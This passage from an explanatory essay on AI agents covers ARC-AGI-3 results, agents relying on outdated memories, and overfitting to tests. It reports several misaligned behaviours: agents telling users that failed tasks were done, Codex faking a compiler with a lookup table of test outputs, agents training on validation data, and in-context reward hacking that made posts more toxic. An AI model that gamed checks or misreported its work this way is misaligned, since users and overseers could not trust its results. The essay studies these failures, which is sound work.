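| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With preserved reasoning, Astra scored almost the same at every reasoning effort setting. With only its own notes, it generally scored higher the more it reasoned, presumably because it could work out again what it had failed to write down. Reasoning was still a poor substitute for memory, since Astra scored 34 points lower with notes at maximum effort than with the adapter at no reasoning effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

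The bottom row is odd because, if that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve. In that case, most of the 61.5 points must have come from keeping a fuller record of the game. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI published scores that separate the adapter's two changes.

Memory problems probably don't explain all of the failure in May. The best evidence is that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the more restrictive harness, where GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, reached only 38.3 per cent with its reasoning preserved, even on the easier public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a test from May in which a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored just 5.2 per cent on the public games. The older models probably lacked both memory and skill at inferring rules, but nobody seems to have rerun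 GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 with their reasoning preserved, so it is unknown how much each weakness contributed.

Comparisons between May and September have other problems. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt to invite models to carry information forward, which may have helped later models take better notes. The public games had been available for months by September, so Astra's training may have included them or similar ones. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the 99.9 per cent score, but a model could still have learned what such games tend to be like. The usual headline comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 per cent, is also between maximum effort and high effort. At the same effort, the difference is 36 or 45 points.

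*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception limits agents in these games more than planning does. This may be true of weaker models, which receive each frame as a grid of numbers. It fits Astra poorly, because Astra's score at low effort rose from 17.5 to 98 per cent when only its memory changed. Even in March, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on one public game without help and 97.1 per cent with a harness designed by hired researchers around other games. It could evidently perceive that game well enough. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

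### Astra's notation and tools

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved.

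Astra's notes, which are visible in the Standard harness, use a shorthand it invented for each game. The entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, describes a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Another, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing, and facing west. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections in July.

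Shorthand like this is compact and precise enough to be proved wrong, unlike the vague comparisons with other games in May. Prose notes can pile up. An earlier agent described in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accumulated 2,416 memory entries, which it compressed into 106. But most of Astra's published examples record the current situation or a plan, and only a few record rules for how the environment behaves, such as a list of which control lengthens or rotates which mechanism. The examples don't show how Astra arrived at those rules. Its hidden reasoning might, but ARC Prize couldn't see it.

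ARC Prize also ran Astra in the harness from *PRO-LONG* (2026), where it could write and run code. It built its own tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another to model the moving patrols. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared predictions with observations. Opus 4.7 needed such a check in ka59, where nothing had tested the teleporting theory before level 2. Other agents, including the one in *Schema* (2026), write the rules of each game as a program from the start.

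### Newer and weaker models

By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. These scores depend heavily on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent only with the adapter. With the Standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, and Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. The best models are still weak at deciding what to write down.

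Many cheaper models still score about what the leaders did in the spring. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, scored 2.6 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October, scored 0.42. Yet Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees a few examples of a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. Inferring a rule from supplied examples seems much easier than producing the examples oneself. Training may exaggerate the gap, because the foundation suspects that leading models have practised on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2.

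A purpose-built harness can make up for much of a model's difficulty in learning unfamiliar rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open-weight Qwen model on a single graphics card. The agent tests hypotheses about a game in short batches of actions, then saves the confirmed rules and the ruled-out hypotheses in files that persist beyond its context window. It scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Saving the ruled-out hypotheses is a sensible precaution against returning to them, but Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

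### Noise and open-ended goals

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, an action that fails once will fail again in the same situation, so repeating it wastes a move. For the same reason, one counterexample is enough to reject a rule, as long as the agent has identified the situation correctly.

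Drawing conclusions from single trials causes mistakes in a noisy environment. If the right key opens a lock only 90 per cent of the time, an agent that discards a key after one failure will sometimes discard the right one. A score based on action efficiency rewards agents for relying on single trials. Claude Fable 5.1 took the same risk in TasteVal, where it rarely repeated an experiment.

There seems to be no comparable test of how leading models learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment when actions sometimes fail at random. The evidence on open-ended goals is indirect, because research tasks like Epoch AI's require much more than discovering rules. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and according to Faisal it will test whether models can create new ideas. That would address the limitation of fixed goals, but not necessarily the absence of random failures.

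The games also give agents little reason to doubt a rule once they have confirmed it. Later levels add new mechanics, but players are supposed to reuse what they learned earlier. An agent could score 100 per cent without having to notice that a rule it had correctly learned no longer held.

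## Stale models after the world changes

Outside games like ARC-AGI-3, something an agent learned correctly can stop being true. A software company may rename a field, a customer may get a new phone number, or a locksmith may change the cellar lock. An agent that learned the old arrangement then has a stale model.

A stale model can be harder to correct than an ordinary mistake because it has worked before and the agent has stopped checking it. So an experienced agent may fail at a task that a beginner would complete by looking up the current instructions.

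### Changes that produce no error

Forgetting factors and change detectors let a filter recover from a change, but both depend on new readings. A radar keeps supplying readings whatever the filter estimates. An agent that reuses a stored phone number doesn't check whether it is still correct, and the result of using it may look the same as before. Suppose a payment app replies "accepted" whether the money goes to a friend or to a stranger who now has the friend's old number. The reply is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the agent's belief about who has the number.

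This change produces no error message or announcement. The agent sees no prediction error unless it looks at something that differs between the old and new situations, such as the name on the payment.

Commercial services often hide errors in this way. For *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to the services of 27 vendors. One people-search service found 28,417 people when the request used the job code "vp" and gave the company size as "51,200". It returned no results and no error when the job code was "vice_president", and it ignored the size and returned 160,884 people when the size was written as "51-200". All 111 bad requests produced an error when the service's machine-readable description specified the allowed values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a sentence in the documentation specified them. Language models that encountered these silent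 failures detected them in 12 per cent of cases, and in 41 per cent they told the user that the data did not exist. These services had not changed, but if one renamed a job code, an agent using the old code could get the same empty result.

### A renamed field

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's experience goes out of date. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. Real software has the same inconsistency. In the documentation and add-ons for the to-do app Todoist, the highest priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others.

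In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event and correctly listed the participants in a field named "attendees". The researchers then switched the calendar to a version that names this field "guests". When the user next asked for a security review with Grace and Erin, the agent also received the current tool definition, a machine-readable description of the tool that listed "guests". The agent wrote "attendees" anyway. The calendar ignored the unknown field, returned a message that the request was accepted, and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

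The experiment compared three groups of agents on the same final tasks. The first group had no experience of the service, the second had completed a similar task on the same version, and the third had completed that similar task on the other version. The agents did the earlier task themselves, and a program checked what the service had stored at the end. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

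| Documentation | What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | A field or value, shown only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete | A field or value, also shown in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete | The meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

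Incomplete documentation gave only the range of a number, such as 1 to 4 for priority, so agents without experience had to guess what the values meant. They did well when the service followed the usual convention. All of them succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40 per cent did when it was month 0. In the other two arms, the user's earlier request had explained what the numbers meant.

The lowest figure, 23 per cent, is the easiest to excuse. The user had told the agent that, say, 4 was the highest priority, and the documentation didn't contradict this. The agent could discover the change only by reading back what the service had stored, which it could always do. The 49 per cent is harder to excuse because the new field or value was already in the agent's context. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition, but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes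 before. I'll do the same."

Experience made agents much less likely to check the documentation. Agents without it searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, but those with experience searched before their first change to the stored data in at most 6 per cent of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. They also rarely told the user that anything was wrong. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

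The models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash also copied its old calls, but it read back the result every time and corrected its mistakes, so it succeeded in every run when the tool definition was typed and the documentation was complete. Under the same conditions, MiniMax-M3 never read back its results and succeeded in 5 per cent of runs.

### Memory files and repeated success

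Agents usually keep experience because they need it, so Xu and colleagues also designed tasks that required it. For example, a user might describe two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. When the earlier conversation was still in the context, success fell from 100 per cent with valid experience to 47 per cent with outdated experience. It fell from 99 to 72 per cent when the agent used a memory file it had written, from 96 to 76 per cent when the harness retrieved only the three most relevant notes, and from 91 to 61 per cent when the agent had saved a reusable script along with its notes.

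Notes may do less damage than a full conversation because agents that relied on them searched the documentation more often, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. In all four designs, the agents nearly always remembered the right people or other details and failed because they used the old interface. Outdated experience was still much better than none, since agents without the memory completed only 3 to 10 per cent of these tasks.

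More experience made the problem worse. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46 per cent of the time after one earlier task, 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten, by which point they had stopped searching the documentation altogether. Relying on memory a little more after ten successes is reasonable, since they are some evidence that a service is stable, but these agents were ignoring evidence they could easily have read. In three of the five kinds of test, the tool definition showed the change.

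### Remedies and their cost

Xu and colleagues then tried adding warnings and instructions for agents with outdated experience in the conversation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
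| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The instruction to search the documentation backfired when it was placed in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context. Agents followed it in 98 per cent of runs during the earlier task but in only 4 per cent during the final one. They had probably concluded that they already knew the documentation, but the version they knew was by then the wrong one. When the instruction was placed next to the request, every agent searched, but searching helped only when the documentation contained the answer.

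Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked well with both kinds of documentation. It took more than twice as many model calls as the same tasks took with valid experience, which was about three. A service can make this check possible with fewer calls by returning the stored record after every change, which raised success from 45 to 79 per cent at 4.6 calls per task. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake but did not act on it.

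Many studies of agent memory would miss most of this effect because the researchers write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues tested agents with a history the researchers had written, in which the earlier task ended with a check of the stored result. Success with outdated experience rose to 88 per cent because the agents copied the check along with the call. Outdated experience lowered success by 11 percentage points relative to valid experience, compared with 54 points when the agents had gained the experience themselves.

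### Stronger models and limited checks

None of the six models in *Experience Rot* is a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the paper doesn't show how often those would fail in the same way. The services were also small and artificial, and each change affected a single detail. The best evidence on leading models comes from a different task in Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), which tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent inherited six short memories about a business and could look up the sources of two before responding to a competitor's price cut. One memory contained a warning against using a targeted discount again, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning.

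The agents looked up the source of the warning in about 20 per cent of runs, less often than if they had picked two memories at random. They followed the warning in 77 per cent of runs where it was out of date. But in all 32 runs where an agent chose to look up the source, it acted on the newer record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show the agents the newer record, they acted on it in 145 of 150 runs. The agents updated well once they saw the correction, but they were bad at choosing what to check. In a later experiment, raising the number of lookups from two to four increased the share of runs that checked the warning from 17 to 89 per cent.

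An outdated memory does less harm when the task already requires the agent to check the current situation. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, tested agents on simulated phones whose messages, calendars and files had kept changing after the agent's memory ended. On tasks that depended on the changed information, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max succeeded 60 per cent of the time without memory and 63 to 72 per cent with the various memory systems. Across all tasks, it did best with both memory and phone search, succeeding 56 per cent of the time with a simple memory system, compared with 29 per cent without memory and 18 per cent without search.

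### Changes that nobody states

Sometimes an agent's records contain evidence of a change, but the agent has to infer what it means. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting. The benchmark has 400 such cases in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Three probes test each case. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day. The third asks for a commuting plan for the week.

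Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2 per cent. When the new message concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, the model passed the direct question 92 per cent of the time and the planning request 71 per cent, but rejected the false assumption only 30 per cent of the time. When the change had to be traced from one fact to another, as with the broken leg, the three scores fell to 69, 55 and 14 per cent. The model therefore often had the information to correct the user but accepted the assumption instead.

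Some of the benchmark's required inferences are doubtful. In one, a user who used to live in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected answer is that they have moved. But they could be on holiday, and a careful assistant would ask. The models tested also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Chao and colleagues improved the results by revising memories as new information arrived, without waiting for a question. Their prototype looks for older entries that the new information may affect and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 per cent with the prototype and 8.7 per cent alone. Most of the prototype's gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, came from rejecting false assumptions, and it still did worse than Gemini on the planning requests.

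Models seem to handle openly stated changes better. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the relevant evidence for 306 questions. It got 36 wrong, and models reviewing the errors attributed 16 of them to outdated values.

Personal preferences are harder still, because a change in someone's life doesn't determine what they will want. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversations with each of 360 users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. The model has to choose which of five replies fits the user's current preference, and often one of the other replies fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. When models got a changed preference wrong,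 they picked the outdated reply more than a third of the time, compared with a quarter if they had picked randomly among the four wrong replies.

Failure to update beliefs seems to explain only a small part of the low scores, although the researchers conclude that it is the main obstacle. In their results, accuracy averaged only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty must lie elsewhere, for instance in finding the preference in a long history or telling similar replies apart. Human annotators reached only 56 to 64 per cent by majority vote. The benchmark kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which probably helps explain why ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

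### Tools that start to fail

Some agents adapt slowly even when a change does produce failures. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent schedules meetings with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group works at a time. Which group works can change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. The agent isn't told about the change, but calls to the wrong tools return a failure message.

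After the second change, when the working group of tools had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never called it in 57 per cent of turns, compared with 39 per cent for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, 34 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 per cent for GPT-5.5. When the working group stayed the same, the failure rates were between 0 and 19 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best mainly because it called several groups on each turn. It completed 87 per cent of its turns, although only a quarter of its calls went to the working tools. This approach is reasonable when an extra call has little downside, but it would be a poor way to send payments.

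Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. On a score from 0 to 1 for keeping to the working tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved. The stronger models could evidently adapt when given a simple policy. The same policy would not have helped in *Experience Rot*, because the outdated call appeared to succeed.

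### When checking is worth the cost

Relying on memory without checking can be rational. In *Experience Rot*, when documentation was incomplete, agents with experience succeeded in 100 per cent of runs if the service was unchanged and 23 per cent if it had changed. Agents without experience succeeded in 63 per cent. If p is the probability that the service has changed, agents with experience have an expected success rate of 1 − 0.77p, which is higher than 0.63 when p is below about 48 per cent.

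Storing answers helps an agent only if few of them go out of date. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, had agents repeat tasks in simulated apps and edited the databases between sessions without telling the agents. An agent with stored answers succeeded 83 per cent of the time when the databases were unchanged and 18 per cent of the time after an edit. An agent that solved each task afresh succeeded 72 and 69 per cent of the time. At these rates, stored answers are better on average if fewer than about 18 per cent of them are out of date. The kind of failure also matters, because after the edits the agent with stored answers acted on the wrong target in 17 per cent of the tasks that required an action, for example by paying the wrong person.

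An agent can also keep its memory and check it before use. Let c be the cost of a check, L the cost of a silent failure, and e the fraction of outdated tasks that the check turns from failure to success. Checking pays on average when

p > c / (eL).

The figures in *Experience Rot* allow an estimate of this threshold, with both kinds of extra work measured in model calls. Reading complete documentation raises the success rate from 46 to 99 per cent, so e is 0.53. When nothing has changed, reading it adds about 0.63 calls to a task.

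| Check | Extra calls (c) | Failures prevented (e) | Break-even p if a failure costs 20 calls | Break-even p if a failure costs 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read complete documentation | 0.63 | 0.53 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Read back the result, complete documentation | up to 3.6 | 0.45 | up to 40% | up to 0.8% |
| Read back the result, incomplete documentation | up to 7.5 | 0.46 | up to 82% | up to 1.6% |

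The figures for reading back are upper limits because Xu and colleagues measured them after a change, when the agents also had to correct their mistakes. Fixing a meeting with the wrong length may take about 20 calls, while preventing a payment to a stranger could easily be worth more than 1,000 calls.

p grows with the time since the agent last checked. If an agent uses a service every day and the interface changes once a year, p is only about 0.3 per cent a day after a check, so the threshold seems to favour trusting memory when changes are rare. But an agent that never checks will fail every day after the change until someone notices.

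Suppose the agent checks on every nth use, and the chance of a change between uses is λ. A change then affects (n − 1)/2 uses on average before the next check, so the expected cost per use is

c/n + λeL(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when n is about √(2c / (λeL)). For reading the documentation, with one change a year and failures that cost 20 calls, this gives a check on roughly every seventh use, at a total cost of about 0.18 calls per use. Checking every time costs 0.63. Never checking costs about 5.3 on average over the first year, because the agent works with an outdated interface for half of it. If a failure costs 1,000 calls, the agent should check every time.

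By this standard, looking things up in 6 per cent of uses would be tolerable when mistakes do little harm, but stopping altogether after ten successes would not be. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a grid game whose conditions shifted every 25 steps. Gathering information carried a penalty, and the stronger models did it mostly in their first few steps and rarely later.

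Some memory systems try to avoid regular checks by counting successes and failures. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, showed that giving both the same weight works badly when a change makes a memory only partly wrong. If its success rate falls from 95 to 75 per cent, each failure becomes five times as likely, while each success becomes only about a fifth less likely. By Bayes' rule, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. With equal weights, the stale memory keeps the points it gained before the change and gains three more for every one it loses. Counting also requires someone to recognise the failures, which is difficult when the change is silent.

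A cheaper check reads only the facts a memory depends on. Ren and Zhang stored each answer with the facts behind it, such as which contact owned a phone number, and had a program compare those facts with the live database without calling the language model. After a change, an agent using this check succeeded slightly more often than one that solved every task afresh, and its cost per success was 26 per cent lower. It acted on the wrong target once, while an agent that reused stored answers without checking them did so 143 times. The saving depends on how many facts must be compared. In a separate simulation, when an answer summarised many records, checking them all took as much work as working out the answer again.

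## Overfitting to feedback

An agent overfits to feedback when it adopts whatever raised a score or passed a check, even where that doesn't work outside the check. This can happen even if the agent checks its work after every change, because the check is limited. A test suite has a finite number of tests, some tests pass or fail by chance, and the suite rarely covers everything the user wants. An agent that runs the same suite a hundred times and always moves towards the higher score may fit both its work and its beliefs about what works to that suite.

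An agent can overfit to feedback by keeping whichever of many revisions scored best by luck, by relying on tests that leave out part of the goal, or by turning a single success or failure into a general rule. More tests of the same kind reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help when the tests leave out a requirement.

### The luckiest of a hundred revisions

Suppose an agent makes 100 revisions of a program, each with a true pass rate of 50 per cent. It scores each revision on 100 tests, with independent errors. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring revision should score about 62.5 per cent on these tests but only about 50 per cent on fresh ones.

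If the scores of k revisions have a standard deviation of σ, the best score exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average. The table gives closer estimates for this example.

| Revisions | Best score with 100 tests | With 1,000 tests | With 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 51.6% |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of tries and shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. It is smaller when the revisions are similar, because similar revisions tend to pass and fail the same tests.

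Real revisions differ in quality, so a high score usually contains some information. If the true pass rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 100 revisions should score about 67.7 per cent, and the best estimate of its true rate is halfway between that score and the 50 per cent average. This is the Kalman gain again, 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. An agent that treats the winning score as the true rate uses a gain of 1. It still picks the right revision, but it overestimates the revision's pass rate and may save a false explanation of why the revision won.

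Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a likely example in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, where a coding agent repeatedly edited another agent's harness. On the 20 Terminal-Bench tasks that guided the edits, the success rate rose from 45 to 52.5 per cent. On 66 other tasks, it fell from 47.7 to 47.0 per cent. Each of the 20 tasks ran twice, so the gain was three more successes in 40 runs.

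### Consulting the same data again

That calculation assumes that the agent chooses all its revisions in advance. In practice it chooses each one after seeing earlier scores, which can make the problem much worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by a simulated coin flip. They used half of the examples for training and set aside the other half, called the holdout, to check the result.

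A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the holdout, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50 per cent on new data.

This happened because the analyst had learned a little about the holdout's accidental patterns from each feature, and the classifier added 500 of these accidents together. Luck in a single choice can't explain the result, since the best of 10,000 useless classifiers, all fixed in advance, would score only about 52 per cent on a holdout of that size. An agent adds accidents together in a similar way when it keeps every small edit that raised its test score.

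To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout. The analyst can't see the holdout data and has to submit each question to an algorithm called Thresholdout:

- It compares the training score with the holdout score.
- If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

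With a threshold of 4 points, this prevented overfitting to the holdout in the experiment. When the researchers made 20 features informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them involve overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this condition because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof also requires about 1.4 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, even with an overfitting budget of one. Their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. An agent with only 100 tests can still use the procedure, but the guarantee won't apply.

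Revealing even less gives a more practical guarantee. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told a research agent only whether its latest model had beaten its best one so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. For given training data and random choices, the agent can therefore reach at most 14 million different models at that point, however cleverly it adapts. With N possible models, n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, the gap between the measured and true error rates is at most

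√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With 5,000 examples and a 5 per cent failure probability divided among the seven improvements, this comes to 4.7 points. With 100 examples it would be about 33 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

### How much research agents overfit

These are worst cases, and Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting in practice. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, worked on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred iterations each. Scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on data the agents never used. The agents did as well or slightly better when they received only the one-bit answers.

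The researchers' explanation is that good strategies are simple. They compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to hold much detail specific to the validation set. A fresh agent given this prompt and the training data roughly matched or beat the original in 38 of 41 cases.

The validation sets were large, though, with at least 5,000 examples each. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports the opposite result with far less data. A coding agent tried to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed 34 methods using results from six models. The average error on those models fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh, held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The methods had to generalise to new models, so the relevant sample size was six. One held-out model is a weak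 test, but it is enough to show that an error of 0.01 points is not a realistic expectation.

Poor measurement can also look like overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain probably overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because an entry chosen by its test score benefits from luck on the test. *AIRA2* attributes the overfitting reported in such work to noisy evaluation, not memorised data. Bugs inflated some scores, and different candidates faced different random splits of the data. The evaluation of the paper's own agent used the same splits throughout, hidden labels, and separate data for the final choice. The agent's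 average percentile rank rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72, with no sign of the decline that overfitting would cause.

Agents overfit readily when they can see the answers and have a reason to use them. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on unseen data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples.

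### Checks that leave out part of the goal

A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In 2024 Pan and colleagues described "in-context reward hacking", in which a language model optimises a measure during use and causes harm that the measure doesn't capture. This happens without changes to the model's weights. In one of their experiments, a model revised its social-media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. Collecting more engagement data would not have revealed the toxicity.

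*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting in coding agents by comparing their scores on tests they could see with their scores on tests they couldn't. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. In one database task, an agent passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, so a query that needed all three failed.

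In the most extreme case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex faked a C compiler by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The fake compiler passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program around Codex discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

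Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which is too broad. Their own analysis found that deliberate exploits were rare, and the database agent may have done its best. *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't count passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of hacking by itself. The distinction matters less for world models, because in both cases an agent that takes the visible score as proof that the program works will hold a false belief.

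The differences were even larger in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents had to build other agents from written requirements, with two example cases to practise on. Eleven of the agents they built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on six hidden cases, which tested requirements that the instructions stated but the examples left out. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, since more than half of the hidden runs of agents built from scratch failed a basic validity check, mostly because the program crashed or timed out.

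Agents can also write their own tests, but an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat the mistake in its tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) reports on agents that added features to software in stages. The agent's own final test passed in 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, only 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. By Bayes' rule, a passing self-test should multiply the odds that the work is right by only about 1.1. When the previous stage had failed, 24.5 per cent of stages with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests.

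Business software gives similarly one-sided feedback. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that received an error message when it used a wrong field name but not when it broke a company policy. The agent nearly always reported success. In one task, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, then wrote working code that followed the rule.

Adding the missing tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. In AgentSWE, providing two examples instead of none raised the hidden scores on two tasks by about 30 points, but four examples were no better than two. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that agents with access to the tests sometimes passed them in a throwaway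 demo and left the library the user had asked for unused or missing.

Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences in stronger models, and neither SpecBench nor AgentSWE includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models may well do better, but tests that omit a requirement still give them no feedback on it.

### Lessons that don't transfer

An agent can also draw too broad a conclusion from a correct result, as Opus 4.7 did when it won a puzzle level while believing in teleportation. The risk has grown as agents reuse lessons more widely. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before retrying the task, so the lesson only has to work for that task. Later systems store lessons as "skills", which are written instructions or code that an agent can retrieve for other tasks.

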